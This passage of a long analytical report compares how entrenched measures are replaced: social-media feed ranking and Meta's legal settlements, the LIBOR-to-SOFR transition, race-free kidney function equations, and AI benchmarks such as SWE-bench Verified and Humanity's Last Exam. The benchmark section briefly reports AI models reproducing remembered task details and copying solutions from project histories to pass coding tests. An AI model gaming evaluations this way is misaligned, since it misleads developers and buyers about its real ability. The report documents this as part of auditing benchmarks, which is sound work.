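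A much larger experiment followed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. They assigned 9,386 people at random to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives:

- promoting posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
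- doing the same while demoting insults and outrage;
- replacing some posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing political posts with ones likely to interest supporters of both parties;
- adding news from 95 credible and politically varied sources.

Participants rated their own party and the opposing one from 0 to 100. Across all five alternatives, the gap between the two ratings narrowed by 1.5 points. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the change was equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of growth. On the broader index of polarization that the researchers chose in advance, the effect was only 0.027 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12 seconds, but time on X rose by 19 seconds. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

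The polarization result could be due to chance, because only three of the ten main outcomes tested showed statistically significant effects. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction. The effect is also similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found, although their figure covers only feelings towards the opposing party. The rise on X is harder to interpret, but it suggests that X's own ranking does not maximise time spent, at least on desktop computers, where the extension worked. The experiment also did not remove engagement ranking, because the extension started from the 30 to 50 posts that each platform had already selected.

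Stray and colleagues conclude that economic trade-offs do not rule out healthier algorithms. That seems right for X, but most of the five rankings would have failed a strict engagement test on Facebook. A satisfaction test would also have counted against them, because the average participant liked the result a little less. Neither test would have measured the reduction in hostility, which four of the five rankings were designed to achieve.

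Choosing a chronological feed doesn't seem to have the same effect. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions, but none on hostility between the parties.

### Lawsuits over engagement-based design

American courts have begun to hold platforms responsible for designs that keep people using them. In September 2025, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law that stops platforms from giving minors a feed ranked using their personal data unless a parent consents. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million after finding that it had knowingly harmed children's mental health. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams'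 *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). In June, the companies failed to have that $6 million verdict overturned, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

Some critics think these cases rest on a mistake. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled platforms' editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. This matters because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

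The New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta in August to pay another $567 million and to limit under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. He did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), he reasoned that restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage because other platforms use these features too. Meta said it would appeal.

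On 26 August Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories and the District of Columbia. According to *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case* (Zahn, Katersky and colleagues, 2026), Meta will pay about $12 billion and limit teenagers to two hours a day by default, which only a parent can change. It must also hide like counts from teenagers by default and offer them a chronological feed that isn't personalised. PPC Land (2026) reported that Meta has six months from the settlement date to make the product changes.

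The chronological feed may have little effect, because teenagers have to choose it. According to a 2021 Meta document quoted in a court case, only 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn on a setting to do so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. These figures also weaken the argument that people must like the algorithmic feed because few turn it off.

The settlement does not require Meta to rank posts differently for users who keep the usual feed. Katharina Kopp, deputy director of the Center for Digital Democracy, says of Meta in the group's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), "Young people's attention is the inventory it sells." The two-hour daily limit caps how much of that attention Meta can sell, but Meta can still rank by engagement during those two hours. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, although the states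 will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

The settlement's terms also depend on what Meta's rivals do. Meta (2026) argues that the protections "will only be truly effective" if TikTok and YouTube adopt them. This is partly self-serving, since Meta would rather its competitors faced the same burdens, but a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open another app. Like a typist who changes keyboards alone, a platform that gives up engagement on its own may end up worse off. The settlement includes an incentive for a joint change. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that if Meta's main rivals accept similar restrictions and comparable payments, Meta will owe the states roughly $5 billion more and must tighten its daily limit and extend its night-time block.

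## Two measures that were replaced: LIBOR and the race term in kidney tests

A bank or borrower that stopped using LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, risked losing out, like a platform that drops engagement ranking alone, because nearly everyone it dealt with used the rate. The US dollar version of this interest rate determined payments on contracts worth some $200 trillion. Regulators and banks still replaced LIBOR, a displacement that took them more than eight years. American kidney specialists moved much faster on a redefinition, removing a term for race from the equation that estimates kidney function.

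### How banks set LIBOR and why it failed

LIBOR was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow without collateral. Each London business day, a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest. It published 35 of these averages, called "settings", one for each combination of five currencies and seven loan lengths, from overnight to 12 months. A company might borrow at three-month LIBOR plus 2%, so that its interest payments rose and fell with the banks' own borrowing costs.

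The submissions were estimates, and the banks that made them could profit from the resulting rate. On a $10 billion derivative, a change of 0.01 percentage points in three-month LIBOR moves a quarterly payment by $250,000. Investigators found that several banks had manipulated their submissions. Barclays agreed to pay a $160 million penalty in 2012 and Rabobank $325 million in 2013, according to the Federal Reserve (Federal Register, 2023).

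Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR. In 2013 a new administrator took over under the supervision of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and both pressed banks to base their submissions on real loans where they could. Better supervision made manipulation harder, but there were still few loans to measure, because most banks had turned to other kinds of borrowing since the financial crisis. Bailey (2017), in *The future of LIBOR*, a speech he gave as head of the FCA, stressed that he did not suspect further wrongdoing, but described one LIBOR setting for which about a dozen banks had made just 15 transactions of potentially qualifying size in all of 2016.

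Most users stayed with LIBOR anyway. The most common reasons they gave the FCA were that others used it, that the alternatives were less established, and that contracts based on them were harder to trade, all of which are network effects.

### A successor rate and an end date

In November 2014 the Federal Reserve convened the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), a group of private firms, to find a replacement for dollar LIBOR. In June 2017 the committee chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the cost of borrowing cash overnight with US Treasury securities as collateral. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has calculated SOFR from actual transactions since April 2018. At first, most of the market probably saw the new rate as insurance against a hypothetical risk, according to the committee's closing report (ARRC, 2023).

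Bailey's speech in July 2017 changed that. He revealed how much effort the FCA had put into persuading banks to stay on the panels, and announced that the banks were willing to continue until the end of 2021. After that, the FCA would not persuade or compel them to stay. He pointed to Switzerland, where serious work on replacing another interest rate had begun only when the rate had an end date. The London date was credible because many of the banks wanted to stop submitting, so the FCA could end LIBOR by no longer asking them to stay.

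The date did slip for some users. On 5 March 2021 the FCA (2021) confirmed that 24 settings would end that December, but that the most important dollar settings would continue until 30 June 2023 so that more of the old contracts could run out. American regulators told banks not to write new dollar LIBOR contracts after 2021. The delay therefore added little to the problem, whereas lenders kept using the old credit score on new loans while new mortgage scores were delayed.

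### Fallback clauses

A fallback clause specifies which rate applies if the usual one is unavailable. Most LIBOR contracts had such a clause, but ARRC found that the common versions worked only for a gap of a few days. Typically someone had to ask banks for quotes, which the banks were unlikely to give. Without quotes, a floating-rate bond would keep paying the last published LIBOR, becoming a fixed-rate bond. Many business loans would switch to the prime rate, which was usually well above LIBOR. Older derivatives contracts had no provision for a failure to get quotes.

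Amending a bond, or a loan with several lenders, generally required every holder or lender to agree, so any one of them could block the change.

To avoid millions of separate negotiations, ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, published a protocol in October 2020. Each firm that signed it accepted new fallback terms in its existing contracts with every other signatory. If 100 firms all have contracts with one another, they need 4,950 negotiations to amend them pair by pair, but only 100 signatures to a protocol. More than 13,500 parties had signed by March 2021, according to Mayer Brown's *FCA Announcement Helps LIBOR Transition for Derivatives to Pick Up Speed*.

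ARRC drafted clauses for new loans and bonds. Some early versions left the parties to negotiate a replacement once LIBOR ended. In 2020 ARRC dropped those versions and recommended only "hardwired" clauses, which name the replacement in advance.

### One loan through the switch

SOFR is normally lower than LIBOR, because a lender who holds Treasury securities as collateral takes very little risk. Replacing LIBOR with SOFR alone would therefore have benefited borrowers at lenders' expense. To prevent this, the parties add a fixed number, called a spread adjustment, to the new rate. ISDA's method used the median difference between the two rates over the previous five years. Clifford Chance's *UK FCA announcement on cessation and loss of representativeness* (2021) explains that the FCA's announcement in March 2021 fixed the adjustment for every LIBOR setting. For three-month dollar LIBOR, it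 was 0.26161 percentage points.

Suppose a company has a $10 million loan at three-month LIBOR plus 2%. On the day of the switch LIBOR is 5.50%, and Term SOFR, a version of SOFR for longer periods that comes from derivatives prices, is 5.25%. The prime rate is 8.25%, and under the loan's old fallback clause the company would pay 1% on top of it. The interest for a 90-day quarter, using the market's 360-day year, would be:

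| Basis for the loan | Annual rate | Interest for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | 5.50 + 2.00 = 7.50% | $187,500 |
| Term SOFR alone | 5.25 + 2.00 = 7.25% | $181,250 |
| Term SOFR with the fixed spread | 5.25 + 0.26 + 2.00 = 7.51% | $187,790 |
| Old fallback to the prime rate | 8.25 + 1.00 = 9.25% | $231,250 |

With the fixed spread, the company pays $290 more than it would have under LIBOR. Without the spread, the lender would have lost $6,250. Under the old fallback clause, the company would have paid an extra $43,750.

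A fixed spread can match LIBOR only on average. Suppose that in a later banking crisis Term SOFR falls to 3%, while LIBOR would have been 4% because lenders had begun to doubt that banks would repay them. The company would have paid $150,000 for the quarter under LIBOR but would now pay $131,540, so the lender would get $18,460 less when its own borrowing may cost more. Bailey saw no benefit to companies or homeowners in paying more interest because banks had become riskier. He accepted that a prudent bank might want its income to match its costs, but doubted that many banks still borrowed the way LIBOR measured.

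According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Adopts Rules to Implement LIBOR Act*, the Federal Reserve phased in the fixed spread for consumer loans over a year so that households would not face a sudden jump.

### Contracts that nobody could amend

Some contracts had no usable fallback clause and no realistic way to add one. New York and several other states passed laws for these contracts, based on a draft by ARRC, and Congress passed the national LIBOR Act in March 2022. The act left a contract alone if it already named a workable replacement. If a contract had no fallback clause, or relied only on polling banks, a rate based on SOFR plus the fixed spread replaced LIBOR automatically. Some contracts let one party choose a new rate. The act protected that party from lawsuits if it chose the official replacement, and imposed that replacement if it didn't choose in time.

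Many contracts under other countries' laws had the same problem. The FCA used a temporary redefinition called synthetic LIBOR for these contracts. The administrator kept publishing some settings under the old name but calculated them from the new rates plus the fixed spread. British law barred regulated firms from using synthetic LIBOR in new financial instruments, and the last settings ended in September 2024. Bailey had asked in 2017 whether it would be better to amend the contracts or the definition of LIBOR, and regulators eventually needed to do both.

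The transition from dollar LIBOR ended eight and a half years after ARRC's first meeting and almost six years after Bailey's speech. ARRC's only estimate of what the private sector spent is "billions of dollars and millions of hours of work". Its working groups alone involved more than 400 firms, organisations and agencies. The committee argues that the parties could have avoided these efforts by including workable fallback clauses in their contracts from the start. The argument is convincing for the protocol and the legislation, but firms would still have had to change their software and build a market in the new rate.

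### The race term in the kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. To measure it directly, they infuse a chemical and track how quickly the kidneys clear it. This is too laborious for routine use, so laboratories estimate GFR from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. That level also depends on other factors, such as muscle mass. The equations therefore include age and sex. Until 2021, the usual American equations also multiplied the result by a fixed factor if the patient was Black.

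The factor came from research in which Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. In the study behind MDRD, an early equation, 187 of the 1,628 patients were Black, and staff assigned race without explicit criteria, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports that the factor raised a Black patient's estimate by 21.2% under MDRD and by 15.9% under its 2009 successor.

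A research group called CKD-EPI developed both the 2009 equation and the 2021 one that replaced it. For patients with raised creatinine, they are:

2009: GFR = 141 × (creatinine/k)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 if female × 1.159 if Black

2021: GFR = 142 × (creatinine/k)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 if female

Here creatinine is in milligrams per decilitre, and k is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. CKD-EPI fitted the new equation to the same data as the old one but without race, so all the other numbers changed slightly.

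For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7, the 2009 equation gives a GFR of 20.7 if he is Black and 17.9 if he isn't, while the 2021 equation gives 19.1 in both cases. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their GFR falls below about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient reached 20 only when the same creatinine level would have given a non-Black patient of the same age and sex 17.3. If GFR falls by 2 points a year, that difference delays the Black patient by about 16 months.

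### The task force's recommendation

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the race term. It objected mainly that race is a social category, not a biological one, so using it in a clinical formula may produce errors. A yes-or-no term also ignores the variation within each group.

The task force considered 26 approaches and compared five of them in detail on accuracy, practicality and effects on patients. Some hospitals had already deleted the race factor from the 2009 equation without changing the rest, but this made estimates for Black patients much too low. In September 2021 the task force recommended that all American laboratories adopt the refitted equation immediately. It also called for wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood, which predicts GFR about equally well for patients of any race.

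Cynthia Delgado, who co-led the task force, noted that earlier recommendations had taken "years, if not decades" to reach practice, according to Healio's *NKF-ASN urge immediate adoption of race-free equations for assessing kidney function* (2021). This recommendation was easier to carry out because laboratories could use the same blood test and needed only to change the formula in their software. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* reports that laboratories immediately saw the change as a chance to standardise their results, and that practical guidance for the switch followed.

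Laboratories adopted the equation voluntarily and at their own pace, but transplant hospitals had a deadline. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national waiting list, banned race-based estimates starting 27 July 2022, ten months after the recommendation.

### Objections about accuracy

CKD-EPI tested the equations on 4,050 people whose GFR researchers had measured directly, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error in GFR points, with a plus sign where the equation overestimated kidney function:

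| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, with the race factor deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, creatinine only | −3.6 | +3.9 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 |

With the new creatinine equation, the gap between the two groups' errors thus grew from about 3 points to about 7.5. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) argues that race should have stayed because the old equation led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, while CKD-EPI's projection implies a smaller drop of about 3.2 million. Some of these people probably do have the disease, since the new equation tends to overestimate their kidney function.

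Defenders of the change reply that the errors are small enough for most decisions. For both groups, more than 85% of the new estimates fell within 30% of the measured value, about the same as before. The old equation was also biased and made Black patients look healthier than they were. Underestimating kidney function can help a Black patient get treatment or a place on the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that is unsafe for people with weak kidneys.

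The critics are right that the creatinine equation lost some accuracy. In *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, Hsu and colleagues also found larger errors when equations omitted race. But Hsu's group and CKD-EPI both consider cystatin C a promising solution, and the last row of the table supports them. The obstacle is that many laboratories don't yet measure it routinely.

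### Giving back lost waiting time

The July 2022 rule did not help Black patients who had already joined the waiting list late because of the old equation. In December 2022 OPTN's board voted unanimously to correct their waiting times, and the policy took effect on 5 January 2023, according to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Hospitals had to search their records for old test results that would have qualified a patient under a race-neutral equation, then move the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of the test. If the man in the example had his blood test in March 2019 but did not qualify until July 2020, he would gain 16 months of waiting time. Hospitals had until January 2024 to confirm that they had checked their lists.

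A study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that more than 21,000 Black candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years by June 2025. This is a large correction, since the average wait for a kidney is three to five years. According to the press release *National policy to remedy harms of race-based kidney function estimation* (2026), the study linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The study compared transplant rates before and after the change, so other developments may have contributed to the increase. OPTN (2024) found that deaths on the waiting list also fell, but they fell for every group.

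The policy did not increase the number of donated kidneys. When one patient moves up the list for a kidney from a deceased donor, others move down.

A correction like this also depends on old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a transplant centre where 274 Black patients were eligible for a review. Only 109 got time back, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results. Another nine had died, and the rest had left the list or already had a transplant. People whose kidney disease went untested for years probably lost the most time and are the least able to prove it.

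### What made replacement possible, and what stayed

LIBOR's users would not leave one at a time, so they needed a date that applied to everyone. The FCA could set one because the banks that produced the rate wanted to stop. By the time LIBOR ended, SOFR had its own market, the fixed spread left lenders and borrowers little to argue about, and Congress had passed a law covering contracts that a single investor could have kept from being amended.

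Replacing the kidney equation took much less coordination than replacing LIBOR. A laboratory could switch before others did, using data it already had, and OPTN had authority over every transplant hospital.

The spread adjustment kept lenders and borrowers close to the terms they had agreed to, while the waiting-time policy deliberately changed patients' places in the queue. Both approaches were appropriate, because borrowers had signed contracts that used LIBOR, whereas patients had never agreed to wait longer because of race.

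Parts of both old measures are still in use. The fixed spread, which comes from LIBOR's history, will stay in old contracts until they mature. Many business borrowers use Term SOFR, which, like LIBOR, is known in advance for the whole interest period. ARRC wants to limit the use of Term SOFR because the rate depends on trading in SOFR derivatives, and relying on it too much could draw activity away from that market. The committee also recommends fallback clauses in case SOFR ends.

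In American kidney care, creatinine is still the usual first test, and the transplant threshold is still 20. The 2009 equation remains in use elsewhere. Europe's federation of clinical laboratories supports it without the separate values for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*. *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* notes that the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares health across countries, used the equation as the reference for its 2021 estimates. The same blood sample can therefore give different estimates of kidney function in Boston and Berlin.

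## Evaluation suites for AI models

AI developers replace their measures much faster than banks replaced LIBOR. An evaluation suite is a set of tests used to score an AI model, and each test is usually called a benchmark. A benchmark can become an industry standard and lose its main sponsor within two years. But some features, such as automatic grading and ranking models by a single number, have outlasted individual benchmarks.

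### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark has a set of tasks, a scoring rule, a comparison set (the other models or people whose results give a score its meaning) and usually a leaderboard. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a real problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model gets credit only if its code passes all the hidden tests, which check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken.

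Scores also depend on how testers run the benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions in over 100 subjects, uses a language model to judge whether an answer matches the correct one. Scale AI, one of its two creators, warns that a different judge model could change the scores slightly. SWE-bench's own leaderboard gives every model the same instructions. This makes the comparison fair, but the programmer Simon Willison points out that it doesn't measure the software that each developer builds around its model.

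Developers quote benchmark results when they launch a model, and VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that companies buying AI watch the rankings closely. Researchers use benchmarks to track and forecast progress, and OpenAI also uses them in safety decisions. Unlike holders of an index-linked bond, most of these users can switch to another test without anyone's permission.

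### Concentration and turnover

Older research suggested that machine learning was settling on a few standard tests. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues, reported that from 2015 to 2020, researchers working on a given task increasingly relied on the same few datasets. It also reported that a small number of elite institutions had created many of the datasets in use. A network effect could explain the reliance on a few datasets, since a result on a standard dataset is easier to compare with earlier work.

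Company announcements in 2025 showed much more variety in benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they released 139 models. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. About 72% were no more than three years old.

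These two studies don't prove that the field moved from relying on a few tests to replacing them often, because one covers research papers and the other covers companies' announcements of their models. A company can pick the tests that suit its model, while reviewers may expect a researcher to use the standard one. Even in the announcements, a few tests were common. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the tenth most common test appeared in 24.5%.

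When developers use many different benchmarks, each one is easier to drop, but models are harder to compare. Developers also disagreed about what the popular benchmarks measured. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, presented it as a test of coding. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to evaluate their own models. A benchmark used only by its maker isn't entrenched, because dropping it doesn't affect other developers, but it gives buyers little basis for comparing models.

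### When a benchmark stops separating models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They compared the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅, on a test with *n* questions:

standard error = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

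saturation index = e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error

The standard error estimates how far apart the two scores could be by chance. The index is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86% on a test with 400 questions. The standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the index is 0.86. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 4.6 points and the index would be 0.47.

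Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which they call high. This count depends heavily on the formula. A standard error normally divides by *n*, not its square root, and with that formula the 400-question test would have an index of only 0.05. They used the square root so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. When they tried the usual formula, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same band on a five-band scale from very low to very high. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are saturated.

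A benchmark's age and size had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with size results partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. The link with age was modest and not statistically significant on its own. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

Some benchmark makers keep their questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, and concluded that secrecy alone won't keep a benchmark useful. But only four of the 60 tests were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It did find that tests curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

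If every leading model gets nearly full marks on a valid test, the models may have mastered the task, so saturation isn't always a fault.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

The original SWE-bench had many faulty tasks. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 tasks from the benchmark, with three engineers checking each one. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which contains the 500 tasks that passed. Developers soon treated it as a standard test for new models.

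By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the instructions never mentioned that name, so a correct solution could still fail.

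If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), so it must have passed at least 57 of them. OpenAI had already found that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the instructions didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's later history. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. The 95% score therefore probably reflects some knowledge of these particular projects as well as coding skill.

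On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and it advised other developers to do the same, though it could not require them to. Developers still reported scores for new models in April and May, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, as the replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate team of engineers put the figure at 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, another audit of the whole set, found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. This range is lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lenient that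 an incomplete fix could pass.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, less than five months after making it. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

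Both benchmarks reused tests that programmers had written to check one particular change, and such tests often reject other correct solutions. The replacement for SWE-bench Verified came quickly but kept the method that had caused many of the original's faults. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for evaluating AI.

### A revised Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was not abandoned, and its developers revised it instead. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote its questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented it as the "final" academic benchmark of its kind, meaning one with short answers that are easy to check. The version published in *Nature* a year later, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*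 (2026), called it "expert-level" instead. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was scoring 59.0%, or 64.5% with tools, according to R&D World (2026).

In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of HLE mentions in their 2025 data came after this report, and conclude that criticism seems to have little effect on a benchmark's popularity. But HLE came out in January, so steady use would have put nearly half of the mentions after the report anyway. The figure shows that use did not fall, but developers might have used HLE even more without the criticism.

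The revised version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as "refined and updated". In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original with HLE-Diamond in its main ranking, at the same 10% weight. This was close to a redefinition, since the new test kept most of the old name and the same role.

### What stays when the tests change

Reasoning benchmarks have traditionally been sets of text-only tasks that are easy to grade, take human experts no more than several hours and are still too hard for AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that this format is obsolete and that new tests must give up at least one of its features. They could use images, take longer, be harder to grade, or include problems no human has solved. Such tests take more time and money to make.

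Tasks have become longer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the nine tests in the company's current index. One, AA-Briefcase, simulates office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. But software or AI models still grade all nine. Automatic grading lets the company test each new model quickly and on the same terms. Doing this with human experts would be expensive. Automatic grading also makes the scores depend on the grading models, which Artificial Analysis replaces from time to time.

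People can grade AI work in fields where they already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the students' solutions. Epoch AI suggests that law reviews and short-story contests could provide similar tests.

The subjects tested have also changed slowly. Baack and colleagues found that ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks tested mathematics. In HLE, 41% of the questions are mathematical and only 9% come from the humanities and social sciences, although its makers describe its coverage as broad. Mathematical answers are usually easier to check automatically than essays, which may help explain why benchmarks favor mathematics. During 2025, however, mathematics and coding appeared less often in announcements, while tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, appeared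 more often.

A test's format can matter more than its original purpose. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions designed for experiments on how people can check AI answers that they lack the expertise to verify on their own. Developers adopted its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, as a general measure of scientific ability. Similarly, the credit score cutoff of 620 began as a prompt for closer review and became a minimum.

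Shared tools also favour familiar formats, because a new coding benchmark will be easier to run if it fits the tools already in use. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety, the other organisation behind HLE, ran the test with a framework called Harbor, fixed faults in the framework and published a version of the test that others can run.

### One index, many versions

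A ranking can keep its name while almost all of its contents change. Artificial Analysis has published its Intelligence Index since January 2024. Between January and the end of October 2026, it dropped six of the index's ten tests and replaced the other four with newer versions. A score of 55 in July therefore comes from different tests than a score of 55 in November.

Artificial Analysis has had to choose between stability and accuracy. In September, it removed GPQA Diamond because the benchmark was saturated, and admitted that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during several major launches (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also increased private tests from 20% to 40% of the index.

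A single number also depends on weights that someone has to choose. In June 2026 the index gave 34% of its weight to tasks for AI agents, 24% each to coding and scientific reasoning, and 18% to general abilities. Since October, four similar categories have had 25% each. Suppose one model scores 60 on agent tasks, 50 on coding, 50 on science and 40 on general abilities, while another scores 51 on everything. The first model wins 51.6 to 51 with the June weights but loses 50 to 51 with equal weights. Differences this small can change the order of the top models, because in July the leading three were within three points of each other, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

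Artificial Analysis can change these weights whenever it likes, since no law or treaty fixes them. The expectation that every new model will have one overall score may be harder to change, because buyers and journalists can understand a rank without reading about nine tests.

### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Replacing a benchmark normally breaks the record of progress, since a model's score on the old test can't be compared directly with another model's score on the new one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to join the records. Their method gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. The predicted score is:

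score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, *a*, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the values that best fit all known scores.

In the invented example below, both benchmarks have a slope of 2. The old one has a difficulty of 1 and the new one a difficulty of 3.

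| Model | Capability | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | Not tested |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 3 | 98% | 50% |
| D | 4 | Not tested | 88% |

Models A and D were never tested on the same benchmark, but B and C were tested on both. B scored 88% on the old benchmark, which puts its capability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and 12% on the new one, which puts it one unit below. The new benchmark is therefore two units harder. With both benchmarks on the same scale, the scores put D three units above A in capability. This works like the chain link in the RPI, except that the overlap consists of models tested on both benchmarks instead of a shared period.

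Ho and colleagues fitted the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the method, with a different scale, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5 scored 161 on the index in June 2026, two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

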